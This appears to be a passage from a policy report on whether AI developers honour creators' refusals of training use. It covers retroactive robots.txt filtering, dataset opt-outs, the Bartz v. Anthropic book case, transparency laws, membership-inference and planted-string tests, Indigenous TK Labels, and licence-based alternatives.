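EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre filtered the training data for their Apertus model to remove old captures of sites that have since blocked AI crawlers. They released the model in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with documentation of its training data. Most of its web text came from public datasets built on Common Crawl, whose captures go back more than a decade. The developers collected websites' robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025 and, if a site blocked AI crawlers by then, removed its pages from every earlier year as well, including years when it had not blocked any crawlers.

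Apertus's developers applied the filter retroactively, removing about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Retroactive filtering comes closer to training compliance than any promise about a crawler does. Such a filter could have removed the archived copy of the Harbour Gazette's ferry article, but not the portal's reprint. Refusals made after January 2025, such as Shoptet's, came too late to affect this version of the model.

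*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), from the same Swiss effort, measures how such filtering affects model performance. The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web data with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, and they call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. The gap was close to zero for general knowledge, but in specialised fields such as biomedical research, models did worse without material from major publishers.

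The researchers also tested training a compliant model first and adding the refused material later. They concluded from the two sets of experiments that specialised abilities may benefit from copyrighted sources late in training. A developer could therefore build a general model without the refused pages and buy licences only for the subjects where those pages matter.

A gap near zero weakens the argument that respecting opt-outs would make models much worse. It also leaves most individual publishers with little bargaining power, since a general model seems to learn much the same things from other pages. But the result comes from small models and from a time when fewer sites opted out. Larger models retain more detail from their training text, so they might lose more. Removing 8% of English text is also a much milder test than removing half, as in Google's document.

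### Opt-outs for code and pictures

BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built The Stack, a collection of public source code mostly from the code-hosting site GitHub. It published a tool that showed GitHub users whether their repositories were in the collection, and anyone who found their code there could ask BigCode to remove it. Removal requests for the second version, which supplied the training code for the StarCoder2 models, were due by 20 November 2023. BigCode then deleted 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, a total of 22,066 files.

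That is a negligible share of a collection that ran to billions of files, so it is very unlikely to have affected the models' performance. The low number doesn't show that other programmers approved, because opting out required them to hear about the project, look up their names and file a request. Liu and colleagues' survey of artists suggests that many people never reach the first step. BigCode also removed code by account, so a copy in someone else's repository could remain.

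BigCode did better than most at passing refusals on to people who used its data. Its terms of use required anyone who had downloaded The Stack to move to the latest usable version, which would leave out code removed since their download. Common Crawl's registry alerts users to refusals but leaves them to decide how to respond. BigCode couldn't see whether people kept using old copies on their own machines, but a developer who did would at least have broken an agreement.

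The start-up Spawning built a search tool, Have I Been Trained, for artists to find their images in LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image links and captions drawn from Common Crawl. Developers had used parts of that list to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2022 its maker, Stability AI, agreed to leave images registered with Spawning out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. Spawning announced in March 2023 that people had opted out more than 80 million images, most of them through partner platforms rather than individual searches. If all of them were in LAION-5B, they made up about 1.4% of it.

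This was an early case of a large commercial developer agreeing to apply someone else's registry when training a model. But the registry mostly listed links and web domains, so like robots.txt it could miss copies at other addresses. Anyone can inspect The Stack, but Stability AI did not publish the training set of Stable Diffusion 3, so outsiders can't count how many registered images it removed or measure what was lost by removing them.

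### Books and other material without a signal

A June 2025 ruling in another American lawsuit, Bartz v. Anthropic, described in unusual detail how an AI company had acquired books. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies: nearly 200,000 from the Books3 dataset, at least five million from the online library LibGen, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it began to buy printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scan the pages. Robots.txt was not relevant to these methods, and the authors who sued did not allege that Anthropic had ignored it.

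Neither method let the authors opt out through a machine-readable signal. A paper book has no metadata that a scanner could read as an opt-out, and the operators of a pirate library have no reason to publish one for an author. The notice on a copyright page reserves the author's rights, but text-extraction software processes it like any other text.

Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had used various selections from its library to train language models. He ruled that this training was fair use, as was scanning books Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. That is far fewer than the seven million pirated files because many were duplicates and the settlement covered only works that met conditions such as timely copyright registration.

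The case also limits what anyone can infer from a crawler's compliance. ClaudeBot obeyed every full refusal in the university experiments, and nothing in the lawsuit contradicts those results. But a novelist whose website refused ClaudeBot could still have had all their books in Anthropic's library. The downloads predate the experiments by at least two years, so they are poor evidence of how Anthropic acquires books now. They do show that developers may acquire an author's most valuable text through routes that web signals don't cover.

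Other sources raise similar problems. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave, which runs a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI developers for training, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Those are allegations, but the route is plausible because Brave sells search results to other companies. The document that Aguilar showed Collins also listed YouTube videos and records of people's search sessions as data that could improve Google's models. A video can contain music, narration or a reading from a novel, and the uploader may not own any of it.

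A pirate site can also turn up in an ordinary crawl. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) points out that a new site of infringing copies may appear before anyone has blocklisted it. If its robots.txt allows crawling, a developer can train on the pirated articles without disregarding any signal.

### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing what they trained on and what they removed. At least some of them have this information internally. The Justice Department's filing cites a pre-training "data card" for a version of Gemini that lists extensive datasets and fills about 55 pages of a trial exhibit.

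Their public documents are much shorter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety and capability report from May 2025, describes a mixture of public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and consenting users, and synthetic data. It also says the company's crawler follows robots.txt. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, names only broad kinds of source: public web pages, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. A publisher can't tell from these descriptions whether its articles came in through Common Crawl, or whether either company removed pages from sites that later opted out.

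Since January 2026, California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data. They must describe the sources or owners of their datasets and say whether the data includes copyrighted works and whether they bought or licensed any of it. They must also give the period in which they collected the data, but they can report its size as a general range. The law's list of required items doesn't mention opt-outs, so a developer could complete every item without disclosing whether it had removed pages that signaled a refusal.

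The European Commission's template for public training summaries, published in July 2025, is more relevant to the question. Developers have to name their crawlers and describe how they respected rightholders' reservations, but they don't have to report how many pages or tokens they removed, the kind of figure Aguilar got from Google in court. They also have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. A large newspaper could look itself up on that list, but most small sites would fall outside the top 10%. Developers report large public datasets separately, by name, so an article they obtained through Common Crawl may appear only as part of "Common Crawl".

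Publishing a summary doesn't prove that it is accurate, either. Kyrychenko and colleagues examined the model documentation that developers prepare under the EU's code of practice, which includes an account of how they filtered their data. They conclude that this documentation relies "exclusively on trust", because the EU's AI Office checks the filtering only after someone has reported or detected an infringement. Rightholders therefore have to find evidence of an infringement before the office makes the check that would provide it.

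The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the broadest recent comparison of company disclosures, suggests that openness has declined. Published in December 2025 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, it gave 13 companies an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true, so even a high score would not show that a company had honoured refusals.

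With fairly modest access, an outside auditor could test whether refused content stayed out of the training data. The developer would need to record each document's source address, capture date and the usage preference that applied at the time, and let the auditor draw a random sample from the final training set. The auditor could then count the refused pages that remained and search for copies of refused articles at other addresses. Apertus's documentation already makes much of this possible.

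## Statistical tests on trained models

Outsiders who cannot inspect a training set can still test the finished model. Training on a text tends to make the model rate that text as more probable, and membership inference uses this tendency to judge whether the text was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that the method could work on commercial classification models. It appeals to publishers because it tests for training rather than fetching, so it could in principle detect an article whose publisher had refused its use, even if the developer got it from an archive or a reprint.

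Statistical tests usually can't show reliably that a large language model was trained on a particular article. They work much better on whole collections, or on text that a publisher has planted to detect training. No published study appears to have used either kind of test specifically on pages whose owners had opted out.

### Scoring a text

A language model gives every token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. The simplest score is the loss, the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A low loss means the model predicted the text well.

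Suppose a model gives five successive tokens of the Harbour Gazette's ferry article the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.80. Another common score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20%. Here that is the last token, so the score is −3.91. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model finds very unlikely, and training on the text raises their probability.

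A model has a low loss on a legal notice whether or not it was trained on that notice, because legal notices are so similar. Some tests therefore compare the model's loss with that of a reference model, ideally one that was not trained on the text.

To test how well a score works, researchers calculate it for texts they know were or weren't in the model's training data. They usually report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

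### Why the early results were too good

Texts published after a model's training data ends are the easiest to identify as unseen. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks, four of which separated seen and unseen texts by date. WikiMIA, for example, compared Wikipedia material from before 2017 with material from after 2023. A page about an election in 2023 contains names and dates that a page from 2016 would not, so a test can tell the two groups apart without detecting any effect of training.

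*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) demonstrated the problem by using simple "blind" classifiers, which separated the seen texts from the unseen ones without consulting the model. Differences other than date can also make the two sets separable in this way. For a small model in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a test based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.73 on scientific papers, the same as a blind classifier. On ordinary web pages, both had an AUC of only 0.53.

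Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran the standard tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. The researchers attributed this to very large training sets that models pass over only a few times, and to the repetition in web text, which blurs the boundary between seen and unseen text.

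### What newer tests achieve

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) later found that a stronger test, which uses reference models, easily beat chance on pretrained language models. But the test takes a lot of computation, and an outsider can't train models similar enough to a commercial model to serve as references.

Shi and colleagues evaluated 18 less compute-intensive tests on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. They matched texts from the training data with texts outside it for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. Two tests reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them compares a text's loss with how well the text compresses, and its AUC was only 0.59 on data from pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on most of its web pages. When the researchers deliberately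 mismatched the texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of the trace one article leaves in a trained model, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model and inserted 7,814 extra documents. They chose each one by coin flip from a pair of documents similar in type, length and difficulty. The released version of the model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it was a nearly perfect reference for comparison.

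For new documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but with the threshold set to flag only 1% of unseen documents, the test caught just 3.8% of the seen ones. If a newspaper tested 100,000 articles and the developer had trained on 200 of them, the test would flag about eight of the 200, along with about 998 articles the developer never used. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of text caught 31.4% of seen documents, but it did far better on short forum posts than on scientific papers, of which it caught 12.5%.

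Collections are much easier to test because the random variation between documents averages out. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. They needed 87 pairs when they used a weaker reference that an outsider could download, an earlier version of the same model. A large newspaper has far more articles than that, but it also needs comparable articles that the developer can't have trained on. When the researchers compared 13 unseen scientific papers with unseen forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because they resembled other scientific papers the model had trained on.

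The test caught 6% of scientific papers that appeared once in the training data and 79% of those that appeared eight times. A widely reprinted article is therefore easier to detect, unless the developer removes the duplicates. After further training turned the model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

### The paywalled O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), from a research group called the AI Disclosures Project, is the best-known use of membership inference against a commercial developer. It tested three OpenAI models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Parts of each book were free to preview, and the rest was behind a paywall.

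They used a multiple-choice quiz instead of the loss. Each question gave the model a paragraph from a book alongside three machine-written paraphrases and asked which was the original. The researchers put the four options in all 24 possible orders and averaged the model's success rate for each book. The AUC then measured how well these rates separated books published before the model's training cutoff from books published after it. The brackets in this table give 95% confidence intervals:

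| Model | Paywalled text | Free previews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

The GPT-4o result is suggestive, but it depends on very few books. Only five of the 24 books compared came out after the cutoff. Pairing each of them with each older book gives 95 pairs, and the older book scored higher in about 78. Two of the five had been partly available before the cutoff as early releases. If OpenAI trained on those, the true separation would be larger than the measured one.

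Splitting books by date has the same problem as the early benchmarks, but it is milder because a paragraph and its paraphrases contain the same names and events. Rosenblat and colleagues also tried false cutoff dates. Earlier dates gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for individual paragraphs, against 0.635 for the real one. This gives some reassurance that the date split doesn't explain the whole result, but the interval around 0.635 starts at 0.504, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

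The higher score for paywalled text doesn't establish that OpenAI got past the paywall. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared passages just before and just after the end of each preview, and they now treat it as secondary. They also acknowledge that excerpts could have come from quotations elsewhere or from users' queries, and that the pirate library LibGen held all the books. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, runs the publisher. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored a usage signal, because a paywall is an access control.

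### Planting a random string

Banaei and colleagues could measure false accusations because they had a model trained without the inserted documents. Nobody outside OpenAI has a version of GPT-4o trained without the O'Reilly books. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership inference therefore can't prove that a commercial model trained on particular data. Comparing the published text with an unpublished draft doesn't solve this, because other pages repeat details from the published text. A model that had never trained on a Harry Potter book would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented alternative, because reviews and fan sites in its training data use the name.

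A publisher can test whether a developer trained a model on its web pages by planting random text in them. The publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, choose one by lot, hide it in its pages and keep the other 999 private. After the developer releases the model, the publisher would measure the model's loss on each string and rank the strings from lowest loss to highest. If the developer never trained on the published string, that string is equally likely to take any rank. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so a first place gives a p-value of 1/1000. More generally, the probability of a rank of k or better among N strings is at most k/N.

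This calculation requires no reference model and no assumptions about the rest of the training set. It does require that the string be chosen at random and be so meaningless that nobody quotes it. A p-value of 1/1000 is not the probability that the developer didn't train on the publisher's pages. If 1,000 publishers ran the test on a model trained on none of their pages, on average one would find its string ranked first by chance.

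### How many copies a string needs

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried planted text in a real training run. They inserted traps, passages of machine-generated text, into 7,500 public-domain books, with a different trap in each book. A 1.3-billion-parameter model then trained on these books as part of a 3-trillion-token collection, going over the traps twice. The table gives the AUC of their best overall test, which compares the loss with a reference model's:

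| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps with very many copies stood out. Even 0.748 is modest, because it means a trap would on average beat about three-quarters of the unpublished alternatives. Among 1,000 strings it would typically rank around 250th, which gives a single author no useful evidence. Traps with less predictable wording did somewhat better, at about 0.8.

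Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, put the same string in many documents, and proposed the method as support for a right to opt out. To see whether it would work on a very large model, they tested strings already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The strings were hashes, the random-looking codes that software uses to identify files, which often appear in Stack Exchange posts. Using BLOOM's loss, they could reliably distinguish hashes that had occurred at least 90 times from random alternatives, with a false positive rate below 5%. One 128-character hash was very clearly detectable after only 12 occurrences.

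The gap between 90 copies and 1,000 has several likely causes. BLOOM is more than 100 times the size of the model that Meeus and colleagues used, and it trained on about an eighth as much text. Meeus and colleagues also put all the copies of a trap into one book, and Wei and colleagues noticed that hashes repeated many times in one document left a weaker trace than their number would suggest. A news site that places one string on several hundred articles is therefore more likely to detect training on its work than a novelist who repeats a string within one book. But the figure of 90 may not hold for current models, because Wei and colleagues found that larger training sets weaken the trace while larger models strengthen it.

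A planted string also has to survive the developer's processing. Removing duplicate documents does not delete it, but removing repeated passages could, and so could extracting only the visible text of a page. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting inexact copies, which the removal of repeated passages would miss, but concedes that a developer who knew about the strings and wanted to remove them probably could.

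These tests need the probabilities that a model gives to particular tokens, which the developer of a closed model can withhold. Newer watermarks can be detected in the model's ordinary answers. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a method that edits a text so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, then looks for those pairs in what the model writes. The method detected the mark at p < 0.01 even when marked text made up less than 5% of the tokens. However, this result came from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. In pretraining, a newspaper with 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each would supply less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token dataset.

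### From a trained text to an ignored refusal

Even a conclusive result would not show how the Gazette's article had reached the developer. The model's loss would be much the same whether the text came from the Gazette's own site, the regional portal or the web archive, and it does not depend on whether the Gazette had refused training when the copy was made. A developer could truthfully reply that it had used the archive's copy, made before the refusal.

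Planted strings could help show which edition a developer used and when it was copied, if the publisher varied them. The Gazette could give the portal's edition a different string from its own, and change its own string on the day it published the refusal. A trace of the later string in the model would show that the developer had used a copy made after that day. Each string would still need enough copies to be detectable.

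Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to live retrieval in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They built 20 websites that showed each visiting scraper different details, such as a different home town for the same invented person, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The details in the answers revealed which scraper had supplied each chatbot, and many chatbots gave details that only a search engine's crawler had received. Adding a robots.txt refusal did little to remove a site from the answers once its content had been indexed. This is the closest published work to a planted-text test of refusals, but it covers pages that chatbots look up when answering, not pages their models trained on.

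An equivalent test of training would be fairly simple to set up. The Gazette could divide 400 new articles at random, refuse AI training on half of them, and plant one string in that half and a different string in the rest. If a later model showed traces of both strings, articles from the restricted half had reached its training data by some route. If it showed only the string from the permitted half, the refusal had probably worked. If it showed neither, the test would be inconclusive, because the developer might have skipped the whole site or filtered out the strings.

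## Labels for Indigenous and other cultural material

The Harbour Gazette owns its articles and runs the site that publishes them, so it can refuse AI training by editing a file. Indigenous communities often can't do the same for recordings and photographs of their culture, because outsiders made them and museums or libraries hold them. Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels and the related Biocultural (BC) Labels let a community state its rules for such material, whoever owns it. No published audit appears to have tested whether AI developers read or honour these Labels, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to expect that they do.

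### Who issues the Labels

Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation, maintains the Labels, and communities customise and apply them. There are 30 Labels, according to *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026), which Local Contexts wrote with the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons. Provenance Labels identify the community that has authority over the material, protocol Labels set out its rules for sharing, and permission Labels state which uses it has approved. Every Label has a fixed icon, a title and a unique identifier, but each community can rewrite the description.

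According to Local Contexts' *TK Labels*, these rules cover sacred and ceremonial material, material restricted by gender, and material that people should use only in certain seasons. Communities also label material they made for outreach and want outsiders to see. The Labels can apply to datasets and genetic samples as well as to songs and photographs.

Museums, libraries and researchers use separate tools called Notices. With a Disclosure Notice, a museum acknowledges that an item is Indigenous or that its attribution is incomplete, often as a placeholder until the community adds a Label. An Engagement Notice states that the institution is open to collaboration, and a Collections Care Notice records how staff should look after an item. A developer can therefore learn from a Notice that somebody may have rules about the material, but not what the rules are.

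### Songs in the public domain

In March 1890 Jesse Walter Fewkes, an amateur anthropologist, recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders. The Library of Congress later catalogued these as the "Fewkes Recordings" and named Harvard University as the rights holder. The copyright has since expired.

In 2015 the Library began working with the Passamaquoddy Tribe to correct the record. Elders listened to the songs and identified them. They and other Passamaquoddy speakers agreed to share the songs and their meanings from more than 70% of the recordings for public education, provided that the record included Passamaquoddy names and nobody used the songs commercially. The Library added TK Labels to its catalogue and created a new data field for Indigenous cultural authority.

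A copyright opt-out would have been of little use to the tribe. Nobody holds a copyright to reserve, and the Library controls the robots.txt file on its own website. The tribe also did not want to refuse everyone, since it was happy for people to hear and learn from most of the songs. Its authority over the songs is collective, whereas copyright law based rights on who had made the recording.

Labels can also conflict with copyright licences. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an item with both a CC BY licence, which lets anyone reuse it with credit, and a "TK Community Use Only" Label. They recommend discussing such cases with the community. This is reasonable for a museum with a few contested photographs, but a developer processing billions of pages won't do it for each item. Under the IETF drafts, the most restrictive preference would apply in a conflict, but the drafts' vocabulary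 doesn't include Labels.

### Turning a protocol into a yes or no

A developer has to decide whether each document goes into the training set. The Labels are not specific to AI, as *TK Labels*, an entry in an online catalogue of data signals, points out, so the developer would have to work out what each one implies for training:

| The community's rule | Difficulty at training |
|---|---|
| Credit this community | A model usually can't tell which source taught it something |
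| No commercial use | A university may train a model that companies later use in products |
| Use only in a certain season | The finished model can repeat the material at any time of year |
| Only women, or only men, may have access | The model answers everyone |
| Shared for outreach | The community may or may not count AI training as outreach |

The developer could exclude everything with a restrictive Label. This would be easy to automate and would respect most of these rules, but it might also remove language material that some communities would like models to learn. An assistant that retrieves a labelled page when answering a question could do better because it could check the date and credit the community, which training does not allow.

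### How software finds a Label

Communities create their Labels online, on the Local Contexts Hub. According to Local Contexts' *About the Hub*, an authorised representative must confirm each community account. A Label is therefore better evidence of who made a decision than a platform's default line in robots.txt.

The Hub groups Labels into projects, each with a permanent identifier. A museum puts this identifier in the rights field of its catalogue record, and its software then requests the current Labels from the Hub. The software can recognise the type of Label from its identifier, but the community's own description is ordinary prose.

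An AI developer would find it difficult to check a large crawl this way. Local Contexts' *API Implementation Guide* shows that software without an account key can retrieve only a general overview. Subscribing institutions and researchers can list all public projects, but can retrieve full details only for those they created or joined. Only certified integration partners, such as companies that make catalogue software, can retrieve the details of every public project. According to its *Hub Changelog*, Local Contexts added a way to request registry details in September 2026, also for partners only.

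A developer could still read Labels displayed on museum websites or open a project's public page, but would have to find the Labels one at a time. A free, downloadable list of everything with a restrictive Label would make compliance much easier, although it could also help less scrupulous scrapers find sensitive material.

### Principles and a provenance standard

Labels are one way to put into practice the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE complements the older FAIR principles, under which researchers make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data prepared according to FAIR alone is also easy for AI developers to find and reuse with software. CARE adds that the people the data came from should benefit from it and have a say in its use. But CARE has no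 syntax that a crawler could parse, and its influence depends on institutions choosing to adopt it.

The engineering body IEEE published a more technical document, IEEE 2890-2025, on 14 November 2025. IEEE (2025) describes it as a common set of parameters for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning where the data came from and what has happened to it since. It is a "recommended practice", which means it is advisory rather than mandatory.

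The standard applies to "data actors", which include software and devices as well as people. According to the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025), it is the first standard to make the people in charge of such systems responsible for how they handle this data. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, calls provenance "the first step". A developer that followed the standard would know which documents in its training set came from Indigenous communities, and most of the other precautions described here require that knowledge. The standard would not require the developer to remove those documents.

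### What happens to Labels in a dataset

An auditor could measure the loss of Labels by searching web archives for Hub project identifiers and counting how many remain in the training collections built from those archives. Nobody seems to have published such a count, so the available evidence is about the steps at which a Label can disappear.

Mukurtu, a platform that Indigenous communities use for digital heritage, lets them label both collections and single items. According to Mukurtu's *Using Labels and Notices*, labelling a collection affects only the collection's page, not the items in it. A crawler that goes directly to an item would find no Label unless somebody had added one there too.

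Labels are also easy to lose when somebody copies the data. For example, a Label displayed on a museum's page would normally be missing from LAION-5B, which kept little more than each image's link and caption. In biodiversity research, the *Local Context Project IPT Demonstration* proposes optional fields that would store Labels inside a dataset, so people could see them when working offline. Even a copy that includes the Labels could go out of date, because a community can change its Labels on the Hub and only systems that check again will receive the change.

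The best numbers are for ordinary licences. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, the research group that later produced *Consent in Crisis*, audited more than 1,800 text datasets for training language models. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed, and more than half of the listed licences were wrong, often because they were more permissive than the creator intended. The researchers reduced the share without a licence to about 30% by tracing datasets to their original sources.

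That audit is now old and dealt mostly with curated fine-tuning datasets rather than web crawls, but its results are still discouraging. Every developer knows about licences, which have some legal force, whereas most have probably never heard of TK Labels. If the people who compiled and uploaded these datasets so often lost the licences, they are unlikely to have preserved the Labels.

A community can ask for its material to be removed from a dataset, but only after finding it there. *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on identifying Indigenous knowledge in academic literature, describes how the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which has strict rules against unauthorised data mining, demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it. Deleting data from a repository does not affect models already trained on it.

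### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases. About 2,500 people signed up within ten days, and they supplied more than 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system and declined to sell them to outside companies.

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. OpenAI reported that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Researchers at Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had taken the language without asking the people it belonged to, and called Whisper another case study in colonisation.

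The figure may be too high. OpenAI found that much of its supposed Welsh data was English that its software had misidentified, and the same could have happened with Māori. OpenAI didn't name the websites it had used, so Te Hiku couldn't tell whether its broadcasts were among them. Nobody has shown that any of the audio had a TK Label or a machine-readable refusal, so this case doesn't show a developer ignoring a signal.

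There is no sign that OpenAI obtained the recordings Te Hiku kept on its own servers. Controlling access therefore seems to have protected that collection, but it couldn't keep the Māori language out of Whisper's training data, because other Māori speech was available online. Individual speakers may have willingly published some of it. Even with a perfect system of Labels, someone would have to decide whether one speaker can give permission for a recording when the community claims authority over the language.

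### Licences with conditions

Te Hiku responded with the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. People who want the data must ask Te Hiku for it, respect Māori values, use it only in ways that contributors consented to and return any benefits to Māori. Because developers have to go through Te Hiku to get the data, they can't plausibly claim not to have seen the conditions.

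The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which legal researchers in Africa developed for African datasets, takes a more open approach. Broadly, it gives users in Africa and other developing countries generous rights, while users in richer countries have to share the benefits with the communities that supplied the data. The licence therefore lets small local developers work freely with a dataset without offering the largest AI companies the same terms. However, if anyone can download a dataset under this licence, its owners have to discover a breach and then enforce the terms, whereas Te Hiku can refuse access before a breach occurs.

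Both licences offer less protection once the files are copied to another website, because a contract binds the organisation that agreed to it but generally not a third party that finds the copy. The owner may still have a copyright claim, though not for old material like the Passamaquoddy recordings.

### Creative Commons changes its mind

Creative Commons launched CC signals in June 2025 to let people share their work with AI developers on certain terms, such as giving credit or contributing money to the creator. It relied on developers to follow these terms as a social norm. The Living Library's *A New Social Contract for AI?* argued that such soft governance could fill gaps left by copyright.

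Ten months later, Creative Commons stopped relying on preferences alone. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that people it consulted said "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power". The organisation now wants to address the conditions that make preferences easy to ignore. It has no finished replacement, but in November its *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) set out plans for public alpha testing in 2027.

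This reversal carries some weight because Creative Commons has promoted voluntary sharing for 25 years and has no blocking software to sell. Its own licences have also fallen short. Anna Tumadóttir, its chief executive, recalls in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) that IBM built a dataset for training facial recognition largely from Flickr photographs under CC licences. In many countries, copyright exceptions may allow training regardless of the licence. Hollich (2026), in *Keeping the Internet Human*, therefore advises creators that stricter CC licences do little to prevent AI use but can make a work less useful to people.

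### Institutions, norms and control of access

The main argument for Labels is that they can influence museums and libraries, which decide what to digitise and publish, even if no AI developer's crawler ever reads them. *Implementing Indigenous Data Sovereignty in Rights Management* (Carter, 2026) describes how the Indianapolis Museum of Art at Newfields built Local Contexts' tools into its catalogue. Carter sees this as a natural extension of rights management, since museums already record and respect artists' wishes. If a museum contacts a community before putting a sacred recording online, and then keeps it offline, it does more to keep the recording out of training data than a robots.txt rule could.

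Labels can also inform a willing developer. Without one, the developer would see only that the Passamaquoddy songs are in the public domain and assume that nobody objects to any use of them. Anderson and colleagues describe the Labels as educational, so it would be unfair to judge them only by whether they stop a crawler.

The opposing argument is that education has little effect on a company that gains from ignoring it. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), Māori technologist Amber Craig argues that Māori data should stay in Māori hands rather than go to organisations that "don't care about us". On this view, a Label on a public web page comes too late, because anyone can already copy the material.

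Controlling access protects material that isn't yet public better than Labels do. The Passamaquoddy project already relies on it for the recordings that the Elders did not agree to share, since a Label on a public copy could only mark it as one that should not be there. For songs already online, the tribe has little protection except Labels and the Library's support.

Some advocates want communities to manage access together through "data commons", in which they set the conditions for using their language and cultural data. In October 2026 UNESCO published conclusions in favour of data commons from a meeting it had convened with Microsoft and the research centre The GovLab (summarised in AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026)). Maui Hudson, who co-wrote the guidance on Labels, has joined Verhulst, Harris and colleagues in arguing for data commons, so people who support Labels don't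 necessarily think they are sufficient.

Running such a commons takes staff, servers and legal advice, which many small communities can't afford. Closing a collection may also mean that outside developers have less accurate recordings of the language to work with, and that its speakers get worse tools. Te Hiku partly avoided this by building its own speech recognition, but it had a broadcaster's archive and technical staff.

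## Do Not Track and the privacy signals before and after it

Web privacy has a much longer record of unenforced preferences than Creative Commons, which stopped relying on them after ten months. Since the early 2000s, browser makers have supported several signals about the use of personal data. Two of them, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, are technically almost identical. When either is switched on, the browser adds a short line to every request. No American law made companies obey Do Not Track, but California makes many of them obey Global Privacy Control. Comparing the two gives a rough test of what a legal duty adds to a signal.

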